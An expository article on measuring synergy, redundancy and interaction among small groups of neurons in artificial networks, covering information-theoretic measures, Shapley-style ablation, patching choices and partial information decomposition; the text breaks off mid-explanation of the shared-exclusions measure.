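# Measuring synergy, redundancy and interaction among small sets of neurons

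## What it means for neurons to work together

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of neurons, the smallest parts that a researcher can record or switch off. Researchers measure synergy, redundancy and interaction to find out whether a small group of neurons carries information, or has an effect on the output, that its members do not have individually. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, but it uses older tools from information theory and cooperative game theory.

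### Neurons, attention heads and logits

Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a nonlinearity, a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of the result, and its activation is the value of that coordinate for a given input. A layer of a thousand neurons therefore yields a thousand activations per image or, in a language model, per token (a word or a piece of one). The network's final outputs are the logits, one raw score for each possible answer. A higher logit means a more probable answer, and researchers often track the difference between two logits to measure how strongly the network favours one answer over the other.

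Most current language models are transformers, which also contain attention heads. An attention head moves information between token positions. For each position, it calculates how much weight to give the others and brings in a weighted mix of their information. A head is far larger than a neuron, since it outputs a vector rather than a single number. Some of the main studies of synergy measure heads, and their results may not apply to neurons.

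One reason to study groups of neurons is that the activation of a single neuron can be an ambiguous clue to which concept a network is representing. A neuron that responded to only one concept would be easy to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards blue-related things when a researcher raises its activation. Some neurons do look like this, but many others respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader, a property called polysemanticity. A network can also spread one concept over many neurons.

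Studying the whole layer has the opposite drawback. A layer's full activation holds so much information about the input that finding the label in it is unsurprising, and doing so doesn't show which neurons matter or how they combine. There are also too many subsets to test. A computer can switch off each of the 1,024 subsets of ten neurons in turn, but the number of subsets of a thousand neurons has 302 digits. Small groups are a compromise between single neurons and whole layers.

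### Two questions about a group

Researchers can use recordings alone to study the information in a group of neurons, meaning what an observer could learn from their activations. They need to intervene to study the group's causal effect, meaning how the output changes when some of the neurons stop contributing. They can ablate a neuron, which replaces its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, or patch it, which replaces its activation with the one it had on a chosen second input.

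Two neurons can carry information jointly without interacting in their effect on the output. Let neurons A and B sit in the last hidden layer, each on (1) or off (0) half the time and independently of the other, and let the correct label be "odd" when exactly one of them is on. Neither neuron alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. Now suppose that a third neuron, C, already holds the label, computed by an earlier layer, and that the logit for "odd" is 10C + 2A + B, with the network answering "odd" whenever the logit exceeds 5. Switching A off lowers the logit by 2 if A was on, switching B off lowers it by 1 if B was on, and the effect of switching off both is always the sum of the two separate effects. None of these changes alters the network's answer. Someone recording A and B would find a perfect joint code for the label, even though nothing later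 in the network uses that code.

A neuron that has the same activation on every input carries no information about anything, but setting it to zero may still change a logit by a large amount.

Trained networks show the same split. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and gives each patch a token, to count black shapes on a grid. They trained linear probes, small classifiers that predict the count from a token's activations, and compared the probes' accuracy with the effect of patching, which copies a token's activation from one image into another. In the middle layers, they patched the activation of a shape from an image with two shapes into an image with one. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although that shape was present in both images and the probes recovered the count poorly from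 such tokens. In the final layers, probes on the shape tokens were over 90% accurate, but patching those tokens had no effect.

The late-layer result probably arises because a vision transformer of this kind gives its answer from one extra token, the CLS token, so by the last layers the shape tokens have little or no route left to the output. I would put less weight on the middle-layer result as proof that information was missing. A linear probe cannot read a code like the one in A and B above, so low accuracy may only mean that the count was there in a form the probe could not use.

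The experiment was also run on only one small model with artificial images. It involved whole tokens of 768 numbers each, so its results apply to single neurons only by analogy.

Other evidence also suggests that information can be decodable from a system without the system using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes work on language models by Elazar and colleagues, who erased the information a probe had identified and observed how the model then behaved. They found that the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the task depended on that information.

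### Entropy and mutual information

To put a number on the information question, one first needs a number for uncertainty. The entropy of a variable *Y*, such as the label, is

$$H(Y)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)},$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of each value. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, and one yes-or-no question is enough to learn how it fell. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

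Conditional entropy, *H*(*Y*|*X*), is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains on average once *X* is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

If half the pictures in a set show cats and half show dogs, the label has 1 bit of entropy. A neuron that is on for every cat and off for every dog removes all of that uncertainty, so its mutual information with the label is 1 bit. The information drops quickly as the neuron becomes less reliable. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, work through an example of two linked coins that each look fair but agree 80% of the time. Knowing one coin leaves a little over 0.7 bits of uncertainty about the other, so a neuron that matches the label 80% of the time carries less than a third of a bit about it.

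Mutual information is symmetric, meaning *X* gives as much information about *Y* as *Y* gives about *X*, so it cannot show which variable drives the other. It also cannot show whether a neuron raises or lowers a logit.

With a second neuron in play, the useful quantity is conditional mutual information, the information that one neuron adds for an observer who already has the other:

$$I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)=H(Y\mid X_2)-H(Y\mid X_1,X_2).$$

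Conditioning on a third variable can lower or raise the mutual information between two others. Timme and Lapish illustrate both cases with coins. In the first, three coins always land the same way, so any two share 1 bit, but they share nothing further once the third is known. In the second, two coins are independent and a third shows heads whenever at least one of them does. The two independent coins share zero bits, but they share 0.19 bits once the third is known, because if the third shows heads and the first shows tails, the second must be heads.

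The information in a pair of neurons is the sum of what one gives alone and what the other then adds:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=I(X_1;Y)+I(X_2;Y\mid X_1).$$

The last term may include both information that only the second neuron carries and information that is available only from the neurons in combination. Ordinary mutual information cannot separate the two.

### Copy, OR, AND and exclusive-or

Four small patterns serve as test cases throughout the literature. Each has two neurons that are on or off, and a target that depends on them.

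| First neuron | Second neuron | Copy | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | never occurs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | never occurs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the copy pattern, neurons A and B are always in the same state, and the target equals that state. Either neuron alone determines the target and the other adds no information, which is pure redundancy. In the exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, the target is 1 when exactly one of the neurons is on and 0 otherwise. If the neurons are independent and each is on half the time, neither alone gives any information about the target, but the two together determine it, which is pure synergy.

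OR and AND fall in between, with some redundancy and some synergy in amounts that depend on the definition used. One active neuron determines the output of OR, and one inactive neuron determines the output of AND, but for other inputs the observer needs both neurons. In terms of information, OR and AND are equivalent up to exchanging 0 and 1, but ablation affects them differently because OR needs only one intact neuron and AND needs both.

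Whether a pair of neurons is synergistic depends on the target as well as on the neurons. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, show this with three imaginary visual neurons and four equally likely pictures: a blank screen, a short bar in one place, a short bar in another, and a long bar covering both places. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to a bar in the first place, and neuron 3 responds to a bar in the second. The choice of picture has 2 bits of entropy, and each neuron carries 1 bit about it. Neurons 1 and 2 together carry only 1 bit, because they are copies. Neurons 1 and 3 together carry 2 bits, the sum of what each carries alone. If the target is instead a downstream neuron that fires only for a short bar in either place, the same two neurons form an XOR pair. Neither carries any information about the target alone, but together they carry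 1 bit.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that redundancy makes a system robust because if one part is lost, another still holds the same information. Synergy lets the same number of parts hold more information, but they argue that this also makes the system fragile. The evidence they cite from language models concerns attention heads and larger modules. Ablating the more synergistic heads did disproportionate damage on complex tasks. This evidence does not establish whether small groups of neurons behave the same way.

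### Where the measures came from

The information measures grew out of neuroscience. In the late 1990s Brenner, Strong and colleagues, in *Symbols and synergy in a neural code*, defined synergy as the information in a pair of events minus the sum of what each event carries separately. Recording from a motion-sensitive cell in a blowfly, they found that two electrical pulses close together in time carried up to about 130% more information about the moving image than two pulses counted independently. Gat and Tishby, in *Synergy and redundancy among brain cells of behaving monkeys*, were the first to apply the measure between cells. They found at least one clearly synergistic case in 18 of 19 recording sessions from monkey cortex and none in nine sessions from the basal ganglia, a deeper region. However, the behaviours they tried to detect differed between the two sets, and their method gave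 only lower bounds on the information. The score also has a more basic flaw. It subtracts redundancy from synergy, so a pair with one bit of each scores zero. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, traced the negative values of such scores to this mixing. They proposed defining redundancy first and obtaining the unique and synergistic parts by subtraction, a scheme now called partial information decomposition. Many rival definitions of redundancy followed. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews them and maps which of the desired properties cannot all be satisfied at once.

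The causal measures have a separate, older origin in economics. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 for games in which players form coalitions and each coalition earns some amount. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. Hart describes it in *Shapley Value* (2008) as a central solution concept of cooperative game theory, with uses in economic and political models. To apply it to a network, researchers treat neurons as the players, the neurons left intact as the coalition, and a number such as a logit difference as the earnings. The Shapley value gives each neuron a single share of the total, which does not show whether two neurons depend on each other, so researchers use interaction indices to score pairs and larger sets.

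## Choosing the neurons, the target and the intervention

Information measures and Shapley values both start from a group of neurons picked by a researcher. The researcher must also choose the target, the value that replaces a neuron's activation, and the scale on which to record the output. Each choice affects the result, and changing the scale alone can make an interaction appear or disappear.

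### Ranking neurons one at a time

The most direct way to find candidates is to ablate each neuron in turn and record how much the output changes. This takes one run of the network per neuron for each prompt. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or almost 460,000 in all, so researchers usually estimate the effects instead.

The standard estimate of the effect of setting a neuron to zero multiplies its activation by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. If the activation is 3 and the logit falls by 0.2 per unit drop in activation, setting the neuron to zero should lower the logit by about 0.6. For patching, the estimate multiplies the gradient by the difference between the old and new activations. One backward pass, the calculation also used in training, computes the gradients for all neurons at once.

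The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, which is often wrong. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways it can miss important components. An attention head may already give nearly all its weight to one position, so a small change does almost nothing, though a large one would matter. A component may also raise the output by one route and lower it by another, so the two effects cancel. As a check, the paper suggests patching random subsets of the low-ranked components, which puts a statistical limit on the size of any missed effects.

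Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared two refinements on a subject-verb agreement task, where the model should follow "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between two activations, took ten backward passes. RelP, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations during the backward pass, took one. Keeping the roughly 200 neurons that RelP ranked highest, and setting the others to their average activations, preserved nearly all of the logit difference between the two verb forms. Their results also support defining a neuron as a coordinate after the nonlinearity, because groups of these coordinates were about 100 times smaller than groups chosen from the layer's output vector.

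Neurons can also be chosen by their weights. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) first located the directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations just after layer 18 that hold the answer to an addition problem. They then selected the neurons in layer 18 whose output weights point most strongly along those directions, which left 28. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and zeroing every other neuron in the layer left accuracy at 86%.

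### Grouping neurons that recur together

A ranking shows which neurons matter for a task, but not which of them belong together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons by how often they matter on the same prompts, without choosing a task in advance.

They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt they took the token that the model considered most likely to come next, *ŷ*, and scored every neuron at the last position by

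$$a=\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\right|,$$

where *h* is the neuron's activation. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

Next they built a graph with neurons as its nodes. Two neurons that often make the top five will sometimes do so on the same prompt by chance, so they converted each pair's raw count of shared prompts into a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what the neurons' separate frequencies would predict. They connected a pair only if it shared at least five prompts and had a z-score of at least 8. They then divided the neurons into communities with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for densely connected clusters. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, because no single level of detail suits every mechanism, and pooled the results. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons and removed 17 "always on" neurons,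 which had reached the top five on more than a fifth of all prompts.

The last step was causal, on another ten million prompts. For a community and a set of layers, they measured how far three interventions moved the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes:

- Zeroing the community had to produce a divergence of at least 0.7 (the community is necessary).
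- Zeroing all the neurons in those layers except the always-on ones also had to produce at least 0.7 (the layers matter in the first place).
- Zeroing all the neurons in those layers except the community and the always-on ones had to produce at most 0.2 (the community is sufficient).

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the prompts. As a baseline, the team shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved every community's size and layers. At least one shuffled community passed all three tests on about 3% of the prompts.

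The 10.3% includes every prompt where a community accounts for what a single layer contributes at the last position, which is much less than accounting for the whole prediction. Coverage falls to 8.7% if one community has to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. One of the clearest communities has six neurons in six layers and makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On random prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while keeping only them and four always-on neurons in those layers gave 0.053. Later tests of every subset confirmed that the six can largely replace one another.

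Coverage depended heavily on the choice of score. In a smaller comparison, it was 9.94% with activation times gradient, 6.31% with the gradient alone, and about 2.7% with the activation alone, which was no better than the shuffled groups. Shilov and colleagues checked their score against the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found by a different method. The 40 top-ranked neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons, and 14 of the 15 involved in questions about weekdays.

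### What single-neuron rankings miss

Testing neurons one at a time works poorly for the groups of most interest here. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show why, using an example in which a component C depends on two others, A and B. They distinguish two directions of patching. Noising copies activations from a corrupted prompt, which calls for a different answer, into a run on the original prompt. Denoising copies activations from the original prompt into a run on the corrupted one.

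If C needs only one of A and B, as in the OR pattern, noising either one alone has no effect because the other is enough, so a ranking by single effects puts both at the bottom. If C needs both, as in the AND pattern, noising either one breaks it, and both rank high. Denoising reverses this, since restoring one input is enough for OR but does nothing for AND. A ranking of ablation effects in the intact network therefore misses redundant neurons, and a ranking of restoration effects misses synergistic ones. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this for circuits built from AND, OR and additive gates. A network can easily form such gates. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), which is an OR of *x* and *y*, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. None of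 the three automated search methods in that paper identified both inputs.

Ranking neurons by their individual mutual information with the target can also miss synergistic pairs. Each neuron in an XOR pair has zero mutual information with the target on its own, so the ranking would never select the pair.

Real models contain backups of this kind. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, contribute much of the signal for the correct name. Ablating all three changed the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. The team proved that scores taken from the intact model cannot always distinguish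 a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Ranking heads by single ablation placed a known backup above another head 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking them by how much each head's effect grew after the three name movers were ablated raised this to 94%.

Real backups may not be dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backups are already active in the intact model, where they oppose the main components, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. Seven of the ten heads they could test on the same task fit this explanation. If they are right, a ranking that takes negative effects into account could find backups, but the 60% figure suggests that this is unlikely.

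Two neurons in different layers can also give the same ablation results as an AND pattern when they form a chain instead of combining separate inputs. If A affects the output only through B, ablating either neuron removes the whole effect, and ablating both removes no more. Path patching, which changes A's activation only as B receives it, can distinguish a chain from an AND pattern.

One precaution is to include some candidates that look weak. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, built groups of 12 from the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by gradient estimate. Yavuz acknowledges that this may still miss purely synergistic neurons. The community method partly shares this weakness. A neuron whose gradient is zero on every prompt can never enter the graph, but one with a modest effect has a fair chance because it is compared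 only with neurons in its own layer.

### Choosing the target and the prompts

For a classification task, the network's own answer is often a better target than the correct label. The two differ whenever the network is wrong, and only its own answer reflects what its neurons did. Many studies avoid the problem by keeping only prompts that the model gets right, so their results provide little evidence about how it makes mistakes. In the comparison by Shilov and colleagues, scoring neurons against the token that came next in the text instead of the model's top prediction lowered coverage slightly, from 9.94% to 8.88%.

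The second prompt in a patching experiment matters just as much, because patching can only find neurons that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the first prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the first prompt finds the parts that store the language. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested two changes to the prompt in the two-names task. When they changed the repeated name in the second half of the sentence, patching found only one of the three name movers. When they changed the names in the first half, almost every variant of the method found all three.

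A researcher also has to choose the token position at which to intervene. Shilov and colleagues intervened only at the last token, as did Yavuz, so their results leave out any effect the neurons have at earlier tokens.

### What to put in place of an activation

The three most common kinds of ablation are zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling, which replaces the neuron's value with its value on some other prompt. Patching does the same as resampling, except that the researcher chooses the other prompt for a purpose. Optimal ablation, which is rarer, uses the constant that harms the model least.

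Different targets and interventions can give completely different results for the same neurons. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, ten questions about capital cities with two options each, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". The outcome was the margin, the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no visible effect. The separate effects of the 12 selected neurons added up almost perfectly, and no pair interacted. Zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

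This was a strong result by the usual standards. Yavuz then replaced the same 12 activations with values from other questions about capitals, and the margin changed by 1% or less. Mean ablation also had almost no effect.

This happened because the neurons' activations typically had a magnitude of about 2.5 but differed from their average by only about 0.12 across questions. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the rest of the network relied on, and there was no evidence that they held anything about Paris or Stockholm. They are a real example of the constant neuron described earlier. The experiment is small, and a constant signal may still be necessary for the task, but someone using only zero ablation could easily have concluded that these neurons store facts about capitals.

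*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, splits an activation into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The two ablations should therefore have similar effects when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that in five language models whose average activations were almost zero, the damage from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

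Ahmad and colleagues put every kind of replacement on a single scale. Take two prompts that call for opposite answers, and let *m* be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on them and Δ the activation on the second prompt minus that on the first. Replacing the activation on the first prompt with a value *v* gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

The original activation has a dose of +1, the midpoint a dose of 0, and the activation from the opposite prompt a dose of −1. Zero ablation has a dose of 2*m*/Δ, which varies by neuron. With a midpoint of 2.5 and a difference of 0.25, roughly as in Yavuz's neurons, the dose is 20, far outside the range of −1 to +1 that the two prompts produce.

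The dose affects interactions as well as single effects. Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that were judging statements true or false. In each model, they changed the dose on one or two important neurons and measured the contributions of later neurons and similar components. For 68 of the 81 later components tested, the contribution changed with the dose and was well described by a straight line for doses between −1 and +1. When the relationship is linear, a full swap of the earlier neuron changes the later one's contribution twice as much as moving the earlier neuron to its midpoint, so the measured interaction also doubles.

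Patching a neuron with its value from an alternative input removes information and also supplies evidence for a different answer, which may be why patching sometimes does more damage than zeroing. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating language-related neurons in the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 points with values from an alternative input, 8.5 points with zeros and 6.2 points with averages.

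Even the order of interactions by size can change with the ablation method. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured interactions among three groups of attention heads in the two-names task. The main heads interacted more strongly with heads that lower the correct name's logit than with backup heads, by 0.750 under mean ablation and 0.413 under zero ablation. The three-way interaction rose from 0.319 under mean ablation to 0.601 under zero ablation.

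### Controls

The usual control is a comparison with random neurons, which rules out the possibility that any 12 neurons would have done the same damage. Yavuz's first study shows that this comparison is not enough. A content-matched control replaces the neurons' activations with values from prompts of the same form but different content. If the effect disappears, the neurons were supplying something common to all the prompts. In Yavuz's second study, which used questions that need two facts, these replacements did change the answers, so the control does not reject every group.

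Shilov and colleagues found communities that passed zero-ablation tests, so a content-matched check would be a useful addition. Removing always-on neurons already guards against the worst cases, since a neuron whose signal matters on every prompt would probably have been classed as always-on.

When a claim is about a particular group, removing the comparison group should also do a similar amount of damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched the name movers in depth and in their effect on the output. Removing the 16 best matches did not reveal the backups at all, which shows that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers specifically, not to damage in general.

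### Choosing the scale

Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, ablating either of two neurons alone lowers this to 0.4, and ablating both lowers it to 0.2. Whether the neurons interact depends on the scale used to measure the output. The table is for the case of only two possible answers, where the logit difference is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Scale | Intact | One ablated | Both ablated | Sum of the two single drops | Actual joint drop |
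|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Log probability (base 2) | −0.32 | −1.32 | −2.32 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Logit difference | 1.39 | −0.41 | −1.39 | 3.58 | 2.77 |

On the log scale, each ablation causes a drop of exactly 1 bit, with or without the other, so there is no interaction. On the other two scales, the joint drop is smaller than the sum of the separate drops. Statisticians face the same issue, and *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) gives separate definitions of "no interaction" for differences in probability, log probabilities and log odds.

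The sign of the interaction can change too. Suppose two neurons each independently add 2 to the logit difference. If the intact value is 4, ablating one lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88 and ablating both lowers it to 0.50, so the joint drop is more than twice the sum of the single drops. If the intact value is 0, ablating one lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.12 and ablating both lowers it to 0.02, so the joint drop is well below the sum. On the probability scale, the same pair would look redundant on prompts where the intact probability is near 1 and show the opposite pattern where it is near 0.5.

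There is good reason to prefer the logit difference for language models. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and that the logits are close to a linear function of that total. The effects of independent components therefore roughly add up on this scale, and an interaction suggests that one component changes what another does. The measure also ignores anything that raises both answers' logits equally. Its main weakness is that general damage to the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

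Another problem with probability is that it cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found both of two heads that work against the correct name when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so the other head had almost no room to lower it.

Log probability, which is the training loss with its sign reversed, barely changes when the token's probability is already close to 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%, which adds only 0.01 to the log probability but requires the token's logit to increase by 9.22.

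KL divergence compares the whole set of output probabilities, *p* before the intervention and *q* after it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

This divergence suits a search like the one for communities, where nobody has specified right and wrong answers beforehand, but it is a poor basis for measuring interaction. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a neuron helped or hurt, and for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Two neurons that shift the logits by the same small amount in the same direction therefore produce about four times as much divergence together as either does alone, even though their effects on the logits just add.

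## Measuring the information that two neurons hold about a target

The smallest group that can show synergy is a pair. After recording two neurons, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a target *Y* on many inputs, a researcher can compute the mutual information between each neuron and the target, and between the pair and the target. These three values cannot separate redundancy from synergy, so the researcher must also choose a definition of redundancy, and different definitions can give opposite answers for the same pair.

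The worked examples below use exact probabilities. Estimates from a limited number of recordings have errors of their own, which need separate correction.

### Interaction information

Interaction information is the score that Brenner and colleagues used for pairs of pulses, applied here to two neurons:

$$II=I(X_1,X_2;Y)-I(X_1;Y)-I(X_2;Y).$$

An XOR pair scores 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and a copy pair scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

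In the AND pattern, the target is 1 for only one of the four equally likely combinations, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If *X*₁ is off, the target is certainly 0. If *X*₁ is on, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits remain, so each neuron alone gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The two together determine the target and give all 0.811 bits. The score is therefore 0.811 − 2 × 0.311 = 0.189 bits.

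Authors use different sign conventions. With the subtraction in the order above, which Williams and Beer also use, a positive score means more synergy than redundancy. Co-information is the same quantity with the opposite sign, so a positive value means more redundancy than synergy. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) and *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) use co-information, and the O-information for larger groups follows the same convention. A few authors reverse the sign but keep the name "interaction information". The quickest way to check a paper's convention is to apply its formula to the XOR pattern and look at the sign.

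A score of zero is ambiguous under either convention. Suppose each neuron has four activation levels, enough to hold two bits. Both neurons hold the same random bit *W*. Neuron 1 also holds a random bit *A*, and neuron 2 holds another, *B*. The target has four values, which specify *W* and whether *A* and *B* differ. Each neuron alone gives 1 bit, *W*, and the two together give 2 bits. The interaction information is therefore 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, even though the pair has one bit of redundancy, from the copies of *W*, and one bit of synergy, from the XOR of *A* and *B*.

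### Four atoms and three equations

Partial information decomposition (PID) tries to recover the two amounts separately. For two neurons it has four atoms: redundancy *R*, the unique information *U*₁ and *U*₂ of each neuron, and synergy *S*. They have to add up to the three mutual informations:

$$\begin{aligned}
I(X_1;Y)&=R+U_1\\
I(X_2;Y)&=R+U_2\\
I(X_1,X_2;Y)&=R+U_1+U_2+S
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives the interaction information, *S* − *R*. Subtracting only the second from the third gives the conditional mutual information, *I*(*X*₁;*Y*|*X*₂) = *U*₁ + *S*.

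There are four unknowns and only three equations, so one atom, usually redundancy, needs a definition from outside.

If no atom may be negative, the three equations still limit the values the atoms can take. Redundancy cannot exceed the information in the less informative neuron, and it must be at least as large as any net redundancy. Van Santen and colleagues describe the remaining possibilities as a line segment. Along it, each bit added to redundancy also adds a bit to synergy and removes a bit from each neuron's unique information. For AND, redundancy can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits, and synergy from 0.189 to 0.5 bits.

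The segment shrinks to a point when one neuron gives no information about the target or adds none to what the other gives. XOR and copy are both examples. Every definition with non-negative atoms gives the same answer for them, so they are useful for checking software but not for choosing between such definitions.

Some conclusions hold at every point on the segment. If the interaction information is positive, the synergy is at least that large. If one neuron gives 0.5 bits about the target and the other gives 0.2, the more informative neuron has at least 0.3 bits of unique information. Whether the less informative neuron has any unique information depends on the definition used.

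### Four definitions of redundancy

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* counts at least 19 approaches and finds no general agreement on which is best. The four below cover the main ideas.

**I_min** is the original definition by Williams and Beer. It starts from specific information, which measures how much a neuron reduces the surprise of one particular target value *y*:

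$$I(Y{=}y;X)=\sum_x p(x\mid y)\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}-\log_2\frac{1}{p(y\mid x)}\right].$$

For each target value, I_min takes the smaller of the two neurons' specific informations, and then averages over target values:

$$R_{\min}=\sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(Y{=}y;X_i).$$

I_min compares the neurons separately for each target value because two neurons can give the same average information while one is informative about cats and the other about dogs. But it compares only amounts of information, so if both neurons reduce the surprise of "cat" by 1 bit, it counts that bit as redundant even if they do so in different ways. I_min needs discrete data, so a researcher must first sort activations into bins, although a continuous generalisation now exists.

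**Minimum mutual information (MMI)** sets redundancy equal to the information in the less informative neuron:

$$R_{\mathrm{MMI}}=\min\{I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

Minimum mutual information (MMI) sets redundancy to its largest possible value, which is the mutual information between the weaker neuron and the target. The weaker neuron therefore never has any unique information, and synergy is the information it adds when the stronger neuron is already known. MMI works with any data for which a researcher can estimate mutual information, including continuous activations, and it takes almost no computation beyond that estimate.

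The main theoretical support for MMI is a proof in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (Barrett, 2014) that several other definitions, including I_min and BROJA (defined next), reduce to MMI when the neurons and the target are jointly Gaussian and the target is a single number. The result does not extend to targets with several dimensions. It also only loosely supports most work on artificial networks, because labels and tokens are not Gaussian, and neither are activations that the nonlinearity sets to exactly zero on many inputs.

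**BROJA**, named after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, starts from a practical test of unique information. An agent sees one neuron's activation and picks an action, with a reward that depends on the action and the target's value. Neuron 1 has unique information if, for some set of actions and rewards, an agent who sees neuron 1 does better on average than an agent who sees neuron 2. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies that neuron 1 has no unique information exactly when adding suitable noise to neuron 2's activation can reproduce neuron 1's relation to the target.

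This test depends only on how each neuron separately relates to the target. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore considered every imaginary joint distribution *Q* that preserves those two relations but changes how the neurons relate to each other. They looked for the *Q* in which the pair gives the least information, and defined synergy as the excess of the real pair over that minimum:

$$S_{\mathrm{BROJA}}=I(X_1,X_2;Y)-\min_Q I_Q(X_1,X_2;Y).$$

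The decision test shows only whether unique information is zero, and the minimisation gives the amount. Further support for BROJA comes from a proof that it is the only non-negative measure of this type for which knowing each neuron's separate relation to the target is never enough to show that synergy exists. In its standard form, BROJA needs discrete data. The minimisation is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) gives an algorithm for it.

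**Shared exclusions**, from *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020), treats information as the ruling out of possibilities. Redundancy comes from the possibilities that both neurons rule out. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, explain it through an observer who learns only that at least one of the two neurons has its recorded value:

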